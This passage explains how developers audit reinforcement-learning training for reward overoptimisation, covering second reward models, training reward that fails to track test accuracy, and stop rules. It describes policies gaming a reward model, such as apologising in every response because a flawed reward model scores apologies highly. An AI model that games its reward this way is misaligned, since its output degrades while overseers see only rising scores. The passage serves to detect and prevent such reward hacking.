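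The audit should also compare the current policy's responses with the starting model's to judge whether quality is flat. A substitute that takes less work is to score responses with a second reward model that isn't used to train the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two reward models' scores as a measure of overoptimisation. But if both reward models learned from similar labels, the gap can stay small while quality falls.

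A higher training reward isn't a reason to prefer one run over another. *CircuitLens* (2026) compares ways of choosing mathematics problems for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Across all runs, final training reward correlated at −0.18 with accuracy on other tests. The runs with the lowest reward, 0.265, did best on two of those tests, probably because they had trained on harder problems. A program assigned the reward by checking each answer, so a faulty reward model can't explain these results.

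A narrowing style is often easy to spot by reading the policy's responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If a policy started to apologise in every response, counting the most common phrases at each checkpoint would reveal the change, while the average reward would show only improvement.

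The developer should decide before training which audit results will stop the run, because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad audit. A reasonable rule is to stop if accuracy on clear pairs falls by more than the margin of error, or if people no longer prefer the new policy to the previous checkpoint. The developer can then return to the last checkpoint that passed and correct the reward model before continuing. If the developer retrains the reward model on the audit pairs, the next audit needs new pairs.
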